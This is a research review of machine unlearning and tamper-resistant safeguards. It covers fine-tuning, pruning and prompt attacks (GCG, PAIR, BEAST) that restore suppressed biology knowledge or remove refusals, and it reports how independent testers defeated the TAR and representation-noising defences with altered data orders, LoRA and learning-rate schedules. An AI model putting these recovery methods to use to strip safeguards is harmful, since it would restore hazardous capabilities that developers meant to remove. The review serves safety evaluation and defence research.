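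The main experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a data set with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 airplane images. Siddiqui and colleagues chose unusual images because a classifier is much more likely to get these right if it has memorised them. It can recognise a typical airplane without having seen that picture. When they used typical airplanes, the retrained model classified nearly all of them correctly before any attack, so there was almost nothing to recover.

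The attack trained the unlearned classifier on the retain set for ten epochs, at a tenth of the original learning rate. Several unlearning methods failed almost completely, including circuit breaking, which made some password-locked models harder to fine-tune. Adding 10 or 100 forgotten images to the attacker's data slightly raised the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images left out of training. When the forget set came from all ten classes, the retrained model's accuracy was very low and stayed low, while many of the unlearned models again recovered to nearly 100%.

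Both kinds of model received the same training, so the retain set cannot have taught the unlearned models the right labels. Whatever they regained must have come from information left in their weights. This is cleaner evidence than any attack on hazardous knowledge provides, because in those attacks the attacker's texts might have helped the model answer the test questions.

The attack also worked better with retain-set images because the classifier had already been trained on them. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced them with test images from the same classes, which it had not been trained on, recovery was somewhat weaker. That is hard to explain if the attack only repaired general damage to the classifier's performance, since new images should repair that about as well.

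### Distance and barriers between models

Siddiqui and colleagues then tested whether they could predict from the weights which unlearned models would recover. One measure was the distance between the original and unlearned weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The methods that failed worst had changed the weights very little, while those that resisted better had changed them more, often because they included a penalty on the size of the weights.

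The other measure, linear mode connectivity, describes what lies between two models. A researcher mixes their weights in varying proportions,

mixed weights = (1 − t) × original weights + t × unlearned weights

and measures the accuracy of the mixture as t goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two models are linearly connected. If it collapses somewhere in between, a barrier separates them. The original classifier and the one retrained without the forget set had a barrier between them, although both had started from the same random weights. SCRUB, one of the methods that failed badly, produced a model with no barrier between it and the original. A model in that position can return to the original by a straight path without losing accuracy on the way, which would explain why ordinary training on the retain set so easily takes it back.

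To test whether distance causes resistance, Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods that move the weights further from the original. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the classifier by training it on the retain set. Another trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both resisted the attack much better than the earlier methods. A third method, designed to create a barrier instead, produced a larger one than the other methods but left the weights fairly close to the original and resisted less well, so distance predicted resistance better than barrier size did.

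The resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, so moving the weights far enough to lose the forget set seems to lose other information as well. Distance may predict resistance among methods that train in similar ways, but a large distance doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. A developer could reorder the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, which would move the weights a long way without changing anything the network computes.

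### Whether these results apply to large language models

The image-classifier result agrees with the successful attacks that fine-tuned unlearned language models on retain-set texts or encyclopaedia articles. The classifiers provide the control those experiments lacked, showing that retain-set training can bring back information without supplying it. This makes it more credible that the information was still in the language models' weights too.

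But forgetting the label of an odd picture of an airplane is simpler than forgetting hazardous biology. The label comes from one training example that the developer can identify exactly, whereas a fact about a virus may appear in thousands of documents, and a language model may be able to infer it from others that nobody thought to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues chose images partly to avoid these complications, so their experiments cannot show what difference they make. Information spread over many documents could plausibly be harder to remove than a memorised label, in which case their result would underestimate how much survives unlearning. The information could also be so connected to the rest of a subject that a model recovers it more by inference than from memory.

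The amounts of training differed too. Ten epochs on the retain set come to about 495,000 images, counting repeats. The attack is few-shot only in the sense that it used no forgotten examples, so it is weak evidence of how little training someone would need to attack a language model.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, did not restore unlearned knowledge in the classifiers, although earlier work had shown that it could in language models. They explain the difference by proposing that unlearning makes only tiny changes to each of a language model's many weights, and rounding undoes them. If that is right, unlearned language models stay even closer to their originals than the classifiers did, and fine-tuning should also restore the knowledge easily. Nobody has tested this by retraining a large language model without its forget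 set, which would mean repeating its pretraining.

Researchers can make the comparison for facts they add themselves, as Hu and colleagues did with invented book titles. But the result may not apply to hazardous knowledge, because Deeb and Roger's experiments with birthdays suggest that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than facts learned in pretraining.

The wrapper experiments also leave open how a large model stores a fact after unlearning. A transformer that counts letters has one procedure for one task, and a few neurons can redirect it. A large model may have several overlapping ways of recalling the same fact, so suppressing that fact could involve changes throughout the network. The TinyStories models gave similar results and are closer to real language models, but they only write simple children's stories.

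### Training only a few parameters

Another approach limits how much the fine-tuning can teach. It works on full-sized language models and doesn't require retraining a copy without the data. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters, froze the rest, and measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed. The pattern recurred across tasks, model sizes and families.

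A hundred numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold at most 1,600 bits. That is too little to store the answer key to WMDP-Bio, and hardly enough to encode a new skill that works on questions outside the training data. Most of what the model needed must therefore have already been in the frozen weights. This argument weakens as the number of trained parameters grows. Ten thousand parameters could hold 160,000 bits, so the 95% figure is much weaker evidence than the 50% figure that the capability was already there.

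Some of the gap may also have arisen because pretrained models often continue a question instead of answering it, or answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. If changing a few parameters is enough to correct this, the score could rise steeply while revealing only knowledge that a better prompt would also have shown. The 50% figure is the best case. An ordinary pretrained model has not had its abilities suppressed, so the results don't directly show how many parameters an attacker would need to change to undo unlearning.

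### Counting the bits that fine-tuning supplies

The number of parameters limits how much a model can learn, but the model may learn far less. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs from its training data.

The measure starts from the loss on a single answer, in bits:

ℓ = −log₂(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

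A model that guesses evenly among four options gives the correct one a probability of 1/4, which is a loss of 2 bits. A model that is certain and right has a loss of 0. The excess description length, or EDL, of a training run on n examples is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before the model has trained on it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second after it has trained on the first, and so on. L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. If training lasts several epochs, the sum includes only losses from the first.

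The sum can be understood as the length of a message in bits. Suppose two people have identical copies of the model and the same questions, but only one has the answers. She can send them one at a time, encoding each with the model's current predictions, and both can train their copies on each answer as it arrives. Answers to which the model assigns lower probability take more bits, and the whole message takes ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ bits. Encoding n new answers with the finished model would take n × L_test bits. The difference is the information the model took from the training data that also helps it with new questions.

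An invented example shows how eliciting an ability differs from teaching it. Two models start by guessing on four-option questions, and both end with a test loss of 0.5 bits after training on 100 examples. The first model already had the ability, and its loss falls from 2.0 on the first example to 0.6 on the second, then stays at 0.5 from the third onward. The second model has to learn the subject. Its losses on the first four examples are 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.9, and its average loss over all 100 is 1.5. If its training stopped after four examples, its test loss would be 1.8.

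| | Examples | Sum of losses | n × L_test | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Eliciting | 100 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| Teaching | 4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Teaching | 100 | 150.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 1.00 |

Both models reached the same test loss, but one needed 1.6 bits to get there and the other needed 100. Their EDL per example also moves in opposite directions. When training elicits an existing ability, the first examples contribute nearly all of the EDL and later ones add almost nothing, so the average falls. When training teaches a new ability, the average can rise for a while, because the model does not generalize well until it has seen most of the subject. If a subject has 100 separate parts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover every part.

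The theory also helps explain why one demonstration can be enough. If a model could do a task in any of eight ways and an example fits only one of them, that example provides 3 bits of information by identifying the right one. But an example's contribution to EDL cannot exceed the information in its answer. This limit is consistent with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that unlocking a model takes far fewer worked solutions than multiple-choice answers.

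### What the experiments with EDL found

The EDL paper summarises experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn. In the most informative experiment, they taught a model multiplication in ordinary operator notation before training it on a task that required multiplication. This earlier training reduced the information needed for the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the result now looked like eliciting rather than teaching. Because the researchers had put the ability there themselves, this is good evidence that EDL depends on what a model already knows.

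*Bits That Count* (2026), presented at ICML, reports similar differences for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large fraction of the model's best performance. Reaching a comparable level by teaching took orders of magnitude more information.

The two regimes also differed in how much information small sets of trained parameters could absorb. Methods such as LoRA began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the model already had the ability, and at more than 1 bit per trained parameter when it did not. According to the EDL paper, the reason for these thresholds is still unknown.

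No fixed EDL value separates eliciting a capability from teaching it. EDL depends on the training algorithm, so a different learning rate can change it for the same model and data. A researcher therefore needs a comparison, such as the same training on a model known to lack the capability. Learning the answer format also adds to EDL and can make early training look like eliciting even when the model later learns something new. The EDL paper recommends scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

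Unlearned models could cause a further problem because some unlearning methods make the correct answer much less probable than it would be under random guessing. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand, encoding the first example alone takes about 10 bits. A few such examples could produce a large EDL even though the training only undid the suppression. The EDL per example should still fall quickly if the knowledge is intact, so it would probably be a better guide than the total EDL.

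The formula also requires the training and test examples to be of the same kind, as they are in an attack like Deeb and Roger's. If the model never knew the facts, EDL in such an attack should be close to zero, apart from what the model learns about the format. A clearly higher value would suggest that the facts were still in the weights. The formula doesn't apply directly to benign fine-tuning, where the training data and the test questions differ in kind.

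## A comparison of fine-tuning with other attacks on the same models

The attacks described so far used different models, data and tests, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning recovers more than a good prompt would. Che and colleagues ran both fine-tuning and prompting attacks on the same unlearned models.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

All the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to it, including gradient difference, RMU, and TAR (tamper attack resistance), which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during unlearning. RMU+LAT strengthens RMU by perturbing the model's activations during unlearning. Representation noising makes the activations on hazardous text resemble random noise. The other three are ELM, representation rerouting (also known as circuit breaking), and PB&J, which is named K-FADE in the July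 2025 version of the paper.

Each method used 1,600 passages from the WMDP forget set and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as the retain set. The researchers saved eight copies at even intervals during each run, which gave 64 models, and added a TAR model that its developers had released.

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients to find tokens that make correct answers more probable. BEAST searches for a string without using gradients. In PAIR, a second language model proposes strings and revises them based on how well they worked. The fifth used a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

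The other six attacks tampered with the model's activations or weights. Two added a trained perturbation to the activations, one where the tokens enter the model and one at its fifth layer. Another removed the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least. The remaining three fine-tuned the model. Two of these trained LoRA matrices, one on Wikipedia text and one on biology papers, and the third trained all the weights on biology papers.

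A string optimised for a single question could simply force the model to choose the right letter. Che and colleagues therefore required each prompt attack to use the same string for every question, and developed the prompts and perturbations on 64 questions kept out of the test. They also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with worked examples, but neither attack succeeded, and they left both out of the comparison.

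Fine-tuning also took little compute. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, and PAIR needed 1,920. For fine-tuning, the researchers counted 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes. These counts exaggerate the difference, because one fine-tuning pass can process a batch of 64 texts, but the gap is too large for batch size alone to explain.

### A score for unlearning without collateral damage

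A model that has forgotten everything would do badly on WMDP-Bio, so low accuracy there is not enough. The unlearning score compares the loss of hazardous knowledge with the loss of general ability:

score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

General ability is measured as a weighted average of scores on three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are both multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency. Its grades are out of ten, so they are divided by ten to match the scale of the other two.

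The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses at random on WMDP-Bio but keeps all its general ability scores 1. RMU cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability from 0.65 to 0.59, so its score is (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45, or 0.84. The formula weights a point of general ability and a point of hazardous knowledge equally, though other weightings are possible. The score also describes the model only before any attack.

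### How much the attacks recovered

The table covers the copy with the highest unlearning score from each method. The first three columns of figures are WMDP-Bio accuracies, and the recovered share compares accuracy after the best tampering attack with the original model's 70%.

| Method | Unlearned | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | MT-Bench / 10 | Unlearning score |
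|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
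| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The original model's MT-Bench result was 0.78, and PB&J was the only method that did not lower it.

The best prompt attack gained 2 points or fewer on five of the eight models, and its largest gain was 14 points, on ELM. It also raised the original model's score from 70% to 75%, so some of the larger gains may not come from recovering unlearned knowledge. Tampering recovered at least 70% of the lost performance for every unlearning method except TAR. Representation rerouting had the best unlearning score, but an attack recovered 91% of the lost performance.

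The tampering column gives the best result from any of the six attacks, so the recovered shares don't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. But Che and colleagues state that fine-tuning regained more than 30 points with every method that preserved general ability. RMU's best tampering result was a gain of 31 points, so fine-tuning was enough to recover nearly all of it.

TAR appeared resistant, at 19%, but its model often struggled to write fluently. It scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, where the minimum is 0.1. Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for this reason, and nobody would want to use such a model. But lost fluency can't fully explain the 19%, because gradient difference damaged fluency about as badly and tampering still recovered 93% of the lost accuracy.

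The figures for TAR also differ within the paper. The table shows a gain of 8 points, while the text reports that one of nine fine-tuning runs gained more than 10. The table probably includes only one setting for each type of fine-tuning, in which case it understates the best run's gain.

### One step on 64 biology texts

One fine-tuning run updated the weights only once, using a batch of 64 texts from non-hazardous biology papers. This raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

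So little text can hardly have taught the model the answers. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of

k + (1 − k) / 4

A gain of 25 points requires k to rise by a third of the full test, or about 424 of the 1,273 questions. Each text would have to contain six or seven answers in at most 512 tokens, and the model would have to learn them all from one update.

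The original model's results suggest that the attackers' texts did not contain many of the answers. The model got 30% of the questions wrong, so it had room to improve, but the best tampering attack raised its accuracy by only one point. This is only a partial check, because the questions it got wrong may be the hardest ones. A model that had never learned the biology would be a better control, but the study did not include one.

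The step also did not mainly repair general damage. Only gradient difference and TAR had badly damaged fluency, so at least four of the six models that gained over 25 points could already write well before the step. The fluent models scored between 59% and 63% on MMLU, against the original's 64%, so they could still answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects.

The choice of retain set may help explain why one step was enough. Unlearning had protected the model's behaviour on Wikipedia text but not on ordinary biology papers, so it may have suppressed biology in general. A single step that made ordinary biology papers more probable could then have undone much of that suppression.

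### The limits of 16 steps and 128 examples

Che and colleagues state that all their fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The July 2025 version repeats this. However, the appendix to an earlier version lists nine runs, and four of them exceed both limits:

| Weights trained | Text | Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
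| All | Forget set | 400 | 16 | 2 | 0.00002 | 25 |
| All | Forget set | 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.00002 | 16 |
| All | Biology retain set | 64 | 64 | 2 | 0.00005 | 2 |
| All | Biology retain set | 64 | 64 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| LoRA | Forget set | 400 | 8 | 1 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| LoRA | Biology retain set | 400 | 8 | 1 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| LoRA | Forget set | 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.0001 | 16 |
| LoRA | Biology retain set | 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.0001 | 16 |
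| LoRA | Wikipedia | 400 | 8 | 1 | 0.00005 | 50 |

The first row is also inconsistent with itself, since two epochs of 400 examples in batches of 16 would take 50 steps. No run used 128 different examples. That figure may count 64 examples twice, once for each epoch.

The discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result, but it means that only the five shorter runs can support the broader claim that 16 steps can undo unlearning. The only run on Wikipedia text took 50 steps, so the experiments don't show what benign fine-tuning could do within 16.

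### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Evaluators of closed models mainly worry about prompt attacks, including ones that nobody has tried. Che and colleagues tested whether evaluators could use fine-tuning as a substitute for these attacks. For each of the 65 models, they compared the best of the five prompt attacks with the better of two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers, one using LoRA and the other updating all the weights. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 models.

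The prompt attacks were all public, so the researchers added a private one from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

They call the estimate conservative because, if fine-tuning recovers only a little, prompts will probably recover no more. The five exceptions show that this observed pattern is not guaranteed. The prompt attacks also had to use the same string for every question, which may have made them weaker than attacks tailored to each question.

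The estimate can also be far too high. Tampering raised the model unlearned by representation rerouting to 66%, while the best prompt reached 28%. From the first figure alone, an evaluator would learn that the model still had the knowledge, but not that prompts could barely elicit it. Models from which tampering recovers more are also not reliably more vulnerable to prompts. Among the methods that preserved fluency, tampering recovered the least from RMU, but RMU was the second most vulnerable to prompts.

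Weaker forms of tampering were better predictors. Gains from benign fine-tuning, pruning and the two activation attacks tended to correlate with gains from prompts. The correlations were weaker for the institute's private attack, but the correlations with pruning and benign fine-tuning remained.

The researchers also fitted linear regressions that predicted a model's worst result under any prompt attack from its results under a few other attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method it had not seen. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them improved the reported fit from 0.77 to 0.83. This improvement is modest, but Che and colleagues argue that it understates the benefit, because the prompt attacks they held out closely resembled the ones they kept as predictors, and a new attack might not. Tampering did not consistently help predict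 the average result across prompt attacks.

Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that research should prioritise resistance to tampering because it is a step towards resistance to attacks in general. The comparison with prompts supports this claim only weakly. Testing the claim requires a model that has unlearned a great deal, withstands fine-tuning and still works, and none of the eight methods produced one.

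### Three components behind eleven attacks

To see how far the attacks exploit the same weaknesses, Che and colleagues put the results in a table with 65 rows, one for each model, and 11 columns, one for each attack. Each entry was the gain in WMDP-Bio accuracy. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that can approximately reproduce all the rows:

gains of a model ≈ average gains + c₁ × pattern 1 + c₂ × pattern 2 + c₃ × pattern 3

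Each pattern contains 11 numbers and is the same for every model, so only the three coefficients vary by model. Before the analysis, the researchers multiplied each centred row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, so that badly damaged models counted for less.

Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, so three numbers can largely describe how a model responds to all 11 attacks. The researchers infer from this that the attacks work through related mechanisms. The first pattern mainly separated the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers from the other nine.

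This result is less surprising given that the prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so five of the 11 columns contained much the same information. The fine-tuning gains were also much larger than the prompt gains, and larger numbers have more influence on this kind of analysis unless the researcher rescales them.

The models weren't independent either. Eight copies came from each unlearning run, and an early copy that has forgotten little leaves little for any attack to recover. As unlearning proceeds, every attack has more to recover, so their results could rise together even if the attacks worked in different ways. The count of 64 out of 65 is also affected, because it is closer to eight groups of related results than to 65 separate tests. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the data points are not independent and don't use their p-values as formal tests.

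Grouping the attacks by the similarity of their results showed that fine-tuning includes more than one kind of attack. The results of LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers resembled each other less than those of the prompt attacks resembled those of the attack on activations at the fifth layer. Benign fine-tuning and pruning gave results similar to those of the prompt attacks that use no gradients. An evaluator who runs only one type of fine-tuning could therefore miss capabilities that another type would elicit.

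### Other tests and other models

The predictions worked less well when the test changed. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64 with results on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of dual-use biology. Che and colleagues removed the part of the institute's results that WMDP-Bio accuracy could predict, then checked whether the success of tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio predicted the rest. Most of the correlations were weak, though pruning and benign fine-tuning were again exceptions. The success of a fine-tuning attack on one test may therefore be a poor predictor of a model's performance on another, even within biology.

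A second round of the same comparison used nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to study refusals. Eight had some form of refusal training, and the ninth had been trained to comply with any request. The fine-tuning attacks used 16 or 64 examples and between 2 and 16 steps. Every safety-trained model was vulnerable to them, which agrees with the later TamperBench results. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the one trained to comply.

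Nine models are too few to establish much more. The researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of prompt attacks. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but eight are always enough to explain all the variation in nine centred rows, so a high figure is easier to reach than with 65 rows.

Fine-tuning's success was correlated with that of Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs, but generally did not exceed it, so fine-tuning was not a reliable upper estimate for this attack. Cascade spreads its attempt over several turns of conversation, whereas the researchers gave their fine-tuned models a single request. An evaluator who wants an upper estimate for conversations would probably have to test the fine-tuned model in conversations too.

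All of these results come from one base model with 8 billion weights, and Che and colleagues warn that others may behave differently. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tests prompt attacks more widely, against eight unlearning techniques across Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3. A comparison of fine-tuning with prompts would need the same variety of models, and preferably much larger ones, before evaluators could rely on the 64-out-of-65 result for current commercial systems.

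## Models built to withstand fine-tuning

Short training runs brought back most of the suppressed capabilities described so far. If a capability did not return after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, that might be evidence that the model no longer had it. Some researchers have tried to build models that resist fine-tuning by training them in advance against such attacks, and others by keeping the dangerous material out of pretraining.

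### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only method that kept most of the lost accuracy from returning. It begins with an unlearning step called Random Mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token of hazardous text and trains the model's activations on that token to point in the same direction as the vector.

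The second stage prepares the model for an attack. In each of 750 rounds, the algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have worked less well. The quantity it minimises is

λ₁ × (average of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy does badly on hazardous text, L_retain is low when the model still does well on ordinary text, and the two λs set the balance between them. Computing exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 updates would take far too much computation, so TAR calculates how the attacked copy's weights should change and applies that change to the original weights.

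The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When it was the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, training only made the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps before it fell again. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded high entropy, which means predictions spread evenly over all possible tokens. This eventually held the attacker back at every step of the simulated run.

They tested the result against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and the general knowledge scores come from the parts of MMLU unrelated to biology.

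| | General knowledge | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

On average, the attacks recovered 17% of the suppressed capability with TAR and 86% with RMU. Random Mapping alone resisted the attacks only slightly better than RMU, so TAR's simulated attacks must have produced most of the resistance. Longer simulated attacks also made the resistance last longer. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points. A weaker setting lowered it by only 4.8 points, but accuracy after the attacks then averaged 39.9%.

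TAR did much less to preserve refusals. Averaged across five kinds of fine-tuning attack, a Llama model trained with TAR to keep refusing complied with 63.9% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

### Turning harmful text into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to make refusals last by removing the information that an attacker's training would build on. Their method minimises

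loss on harmless text + α × distance from noise − β × loss on harmful text

The first and last terms amount to gradient difference, with harmful answers as the forget set. The middle term pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise at each layer. If the activations look like the same noise whatever the text is about, later layers can't use them to determine what the model writes.

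Rosati and colleagues applied this defense to Llama-2-7b-Chat and then attacked the model with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. As a control, they also attacked an untrained model with random weights.

| Model | Before attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.72–0.74 |
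| Same architecture, random weights | 0.00 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.82–0.86 |
| With representation noising | 0.05 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 |

The defended model lost almost no general ability, scoring 45% on MMLU against 46% before. It also learned several harmless writing tasks as well as the undefended model did.

The defence depended on changing the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten layers fixed while applying it, an attack with 1,000 examples brought harmfulness to 0.73. They also trained linear probes to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones using the model's activations. The probes were less accurate on the defended model, and an attack didn't raise their accuracy. The researchers took this as evidence that the defence had removed information about harmfulness. However, a model could lose that information and still be able to answer harmful questions.

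The researchers reported that fine-tuning could still defeat the defence if it used a higher learning rate, more data, or harmful questions from a different collection.

### Small changes that overturned the claims

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested both defences on the models their developers had released, using only the kind of attack each was meant to stop. Xiangyu Qi was also first author of the 2023 study that attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples.

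Repeating the developers' attacks was often enough to overcome the defense. The original code for testing representation noising always used the training examples in the same order, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Replacing the developers' training program with a widely used public one made the attack succeed more consistently.

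They also found that 75% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack the defended model. The original scores are therefore weak evidence of how the defence would handle new questions.

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. It reported that two 1,000-step attacks failed completely and a third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated these three attacks, running each five times with the data in different orders, and the best run of each attack exceeded 60%. The best run matters most to a developer because an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result.

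Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault. The public training library had not applied the random seeds they set, so their test attacks used data orders that had already appeared in the defence's training. After fixing this, they confirmed that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the data order, but found it consistent for 500 steps. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

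The learning-rate schedule also affected whether attacks succeeded. One of TAR's original test attacks raised the learning rate gradually from near zero over 30 steps (a warm-up) and then held it constant, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the rate gradually, and the attack succeeded consistently. They made this change after noticing that the gradients were very large in the first few steps of an attack on TAR. The resulting updates probably damaged the model before it could learn anything, and smaller initial steps avoided the damage.

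LoRA also broke TAR, as TAR's developers had already reported. Only 2 of the 28 attacks in the original paper used LoRA, so this failure was not apparent in the average result. The testing was also less varied than the number of attacks suggests, because 20 of the 28 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology data.

These attacks on TAR were far from few-shot. Each ran for 1,000 steps in batches of 32 or 64, and so processed 32,000 or 64,000 texts, counting repeats, whereas ten texts had been enough against an RMU model. TAR did make attacks require more training, which may also explain its good result in the comparison by Che and colleagues, where no attack lasted more than 50 steps.

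### Recovery without the forbidden material

When Qi and colleagues trained the defended models on data without the suppressed material, both defences failed, as ordinary unlearning methods had. Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the representation-noising model's tendency to answer harmful questions, although Rosati and colleagues had reported that the defence could withstand attacks with harmless data. For TAR, 1,000 training steps on the retain set, which contained biology papers outside the forget set, largely restored WMDP-Bio accuracy.

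Representation noising was supposed to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions. The model answered them again after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which could hardly have put that information back, so the method probably didn't remove it. Fine-tuning could instead have changed the model's willingness to answer, since the chat model it started from already refused harmful questions.

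Qi and colleagues elicited suppressed knowledge from one version of TAR without fine-tuning. On the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, the model scored close to 25%, the level expected by chance. When they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format, let the model write freely and then extracted its choice, accuracy rose above 45%. The developers found that their retain set had mistakenly included a good deal of forget-set material, so they had been training the model to keep some of the knowledge they meant to remove.

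A second version, trained on cleaned data, no longer had this weakness, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of the second version's answers to 100 such questions. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. It was 16.4 for these answers, compared with 3.8 for the original model's.

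The second version also got worse at tasks outside biology. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on a programming test fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with harmful requests more often. On one test the rate rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because the unlearning had weakened the original refusal training.

### Claimed and independently measured resistance

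*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature and finds a similar gap between the resistance that developers of defences report and what other groups measure. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other groups' tests, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and ordinary unlearning methods last only dozens. The methods that resist longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

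The gap between claimed and actual durability is real, as the reduction in TAR's figure from 5,000 steps to 500 shows, but comparing a claim measured in examples with a failure measured in steps exaggerates it. With batches of 64, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, so a defence that fails after "several hundred steps" might have withstood tens of thousands of examples, as its developers claimed.

More recent results have not been much more encouraging. Each of the five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in TamperBench failed against at least one attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker may not need to fine-tune at all.

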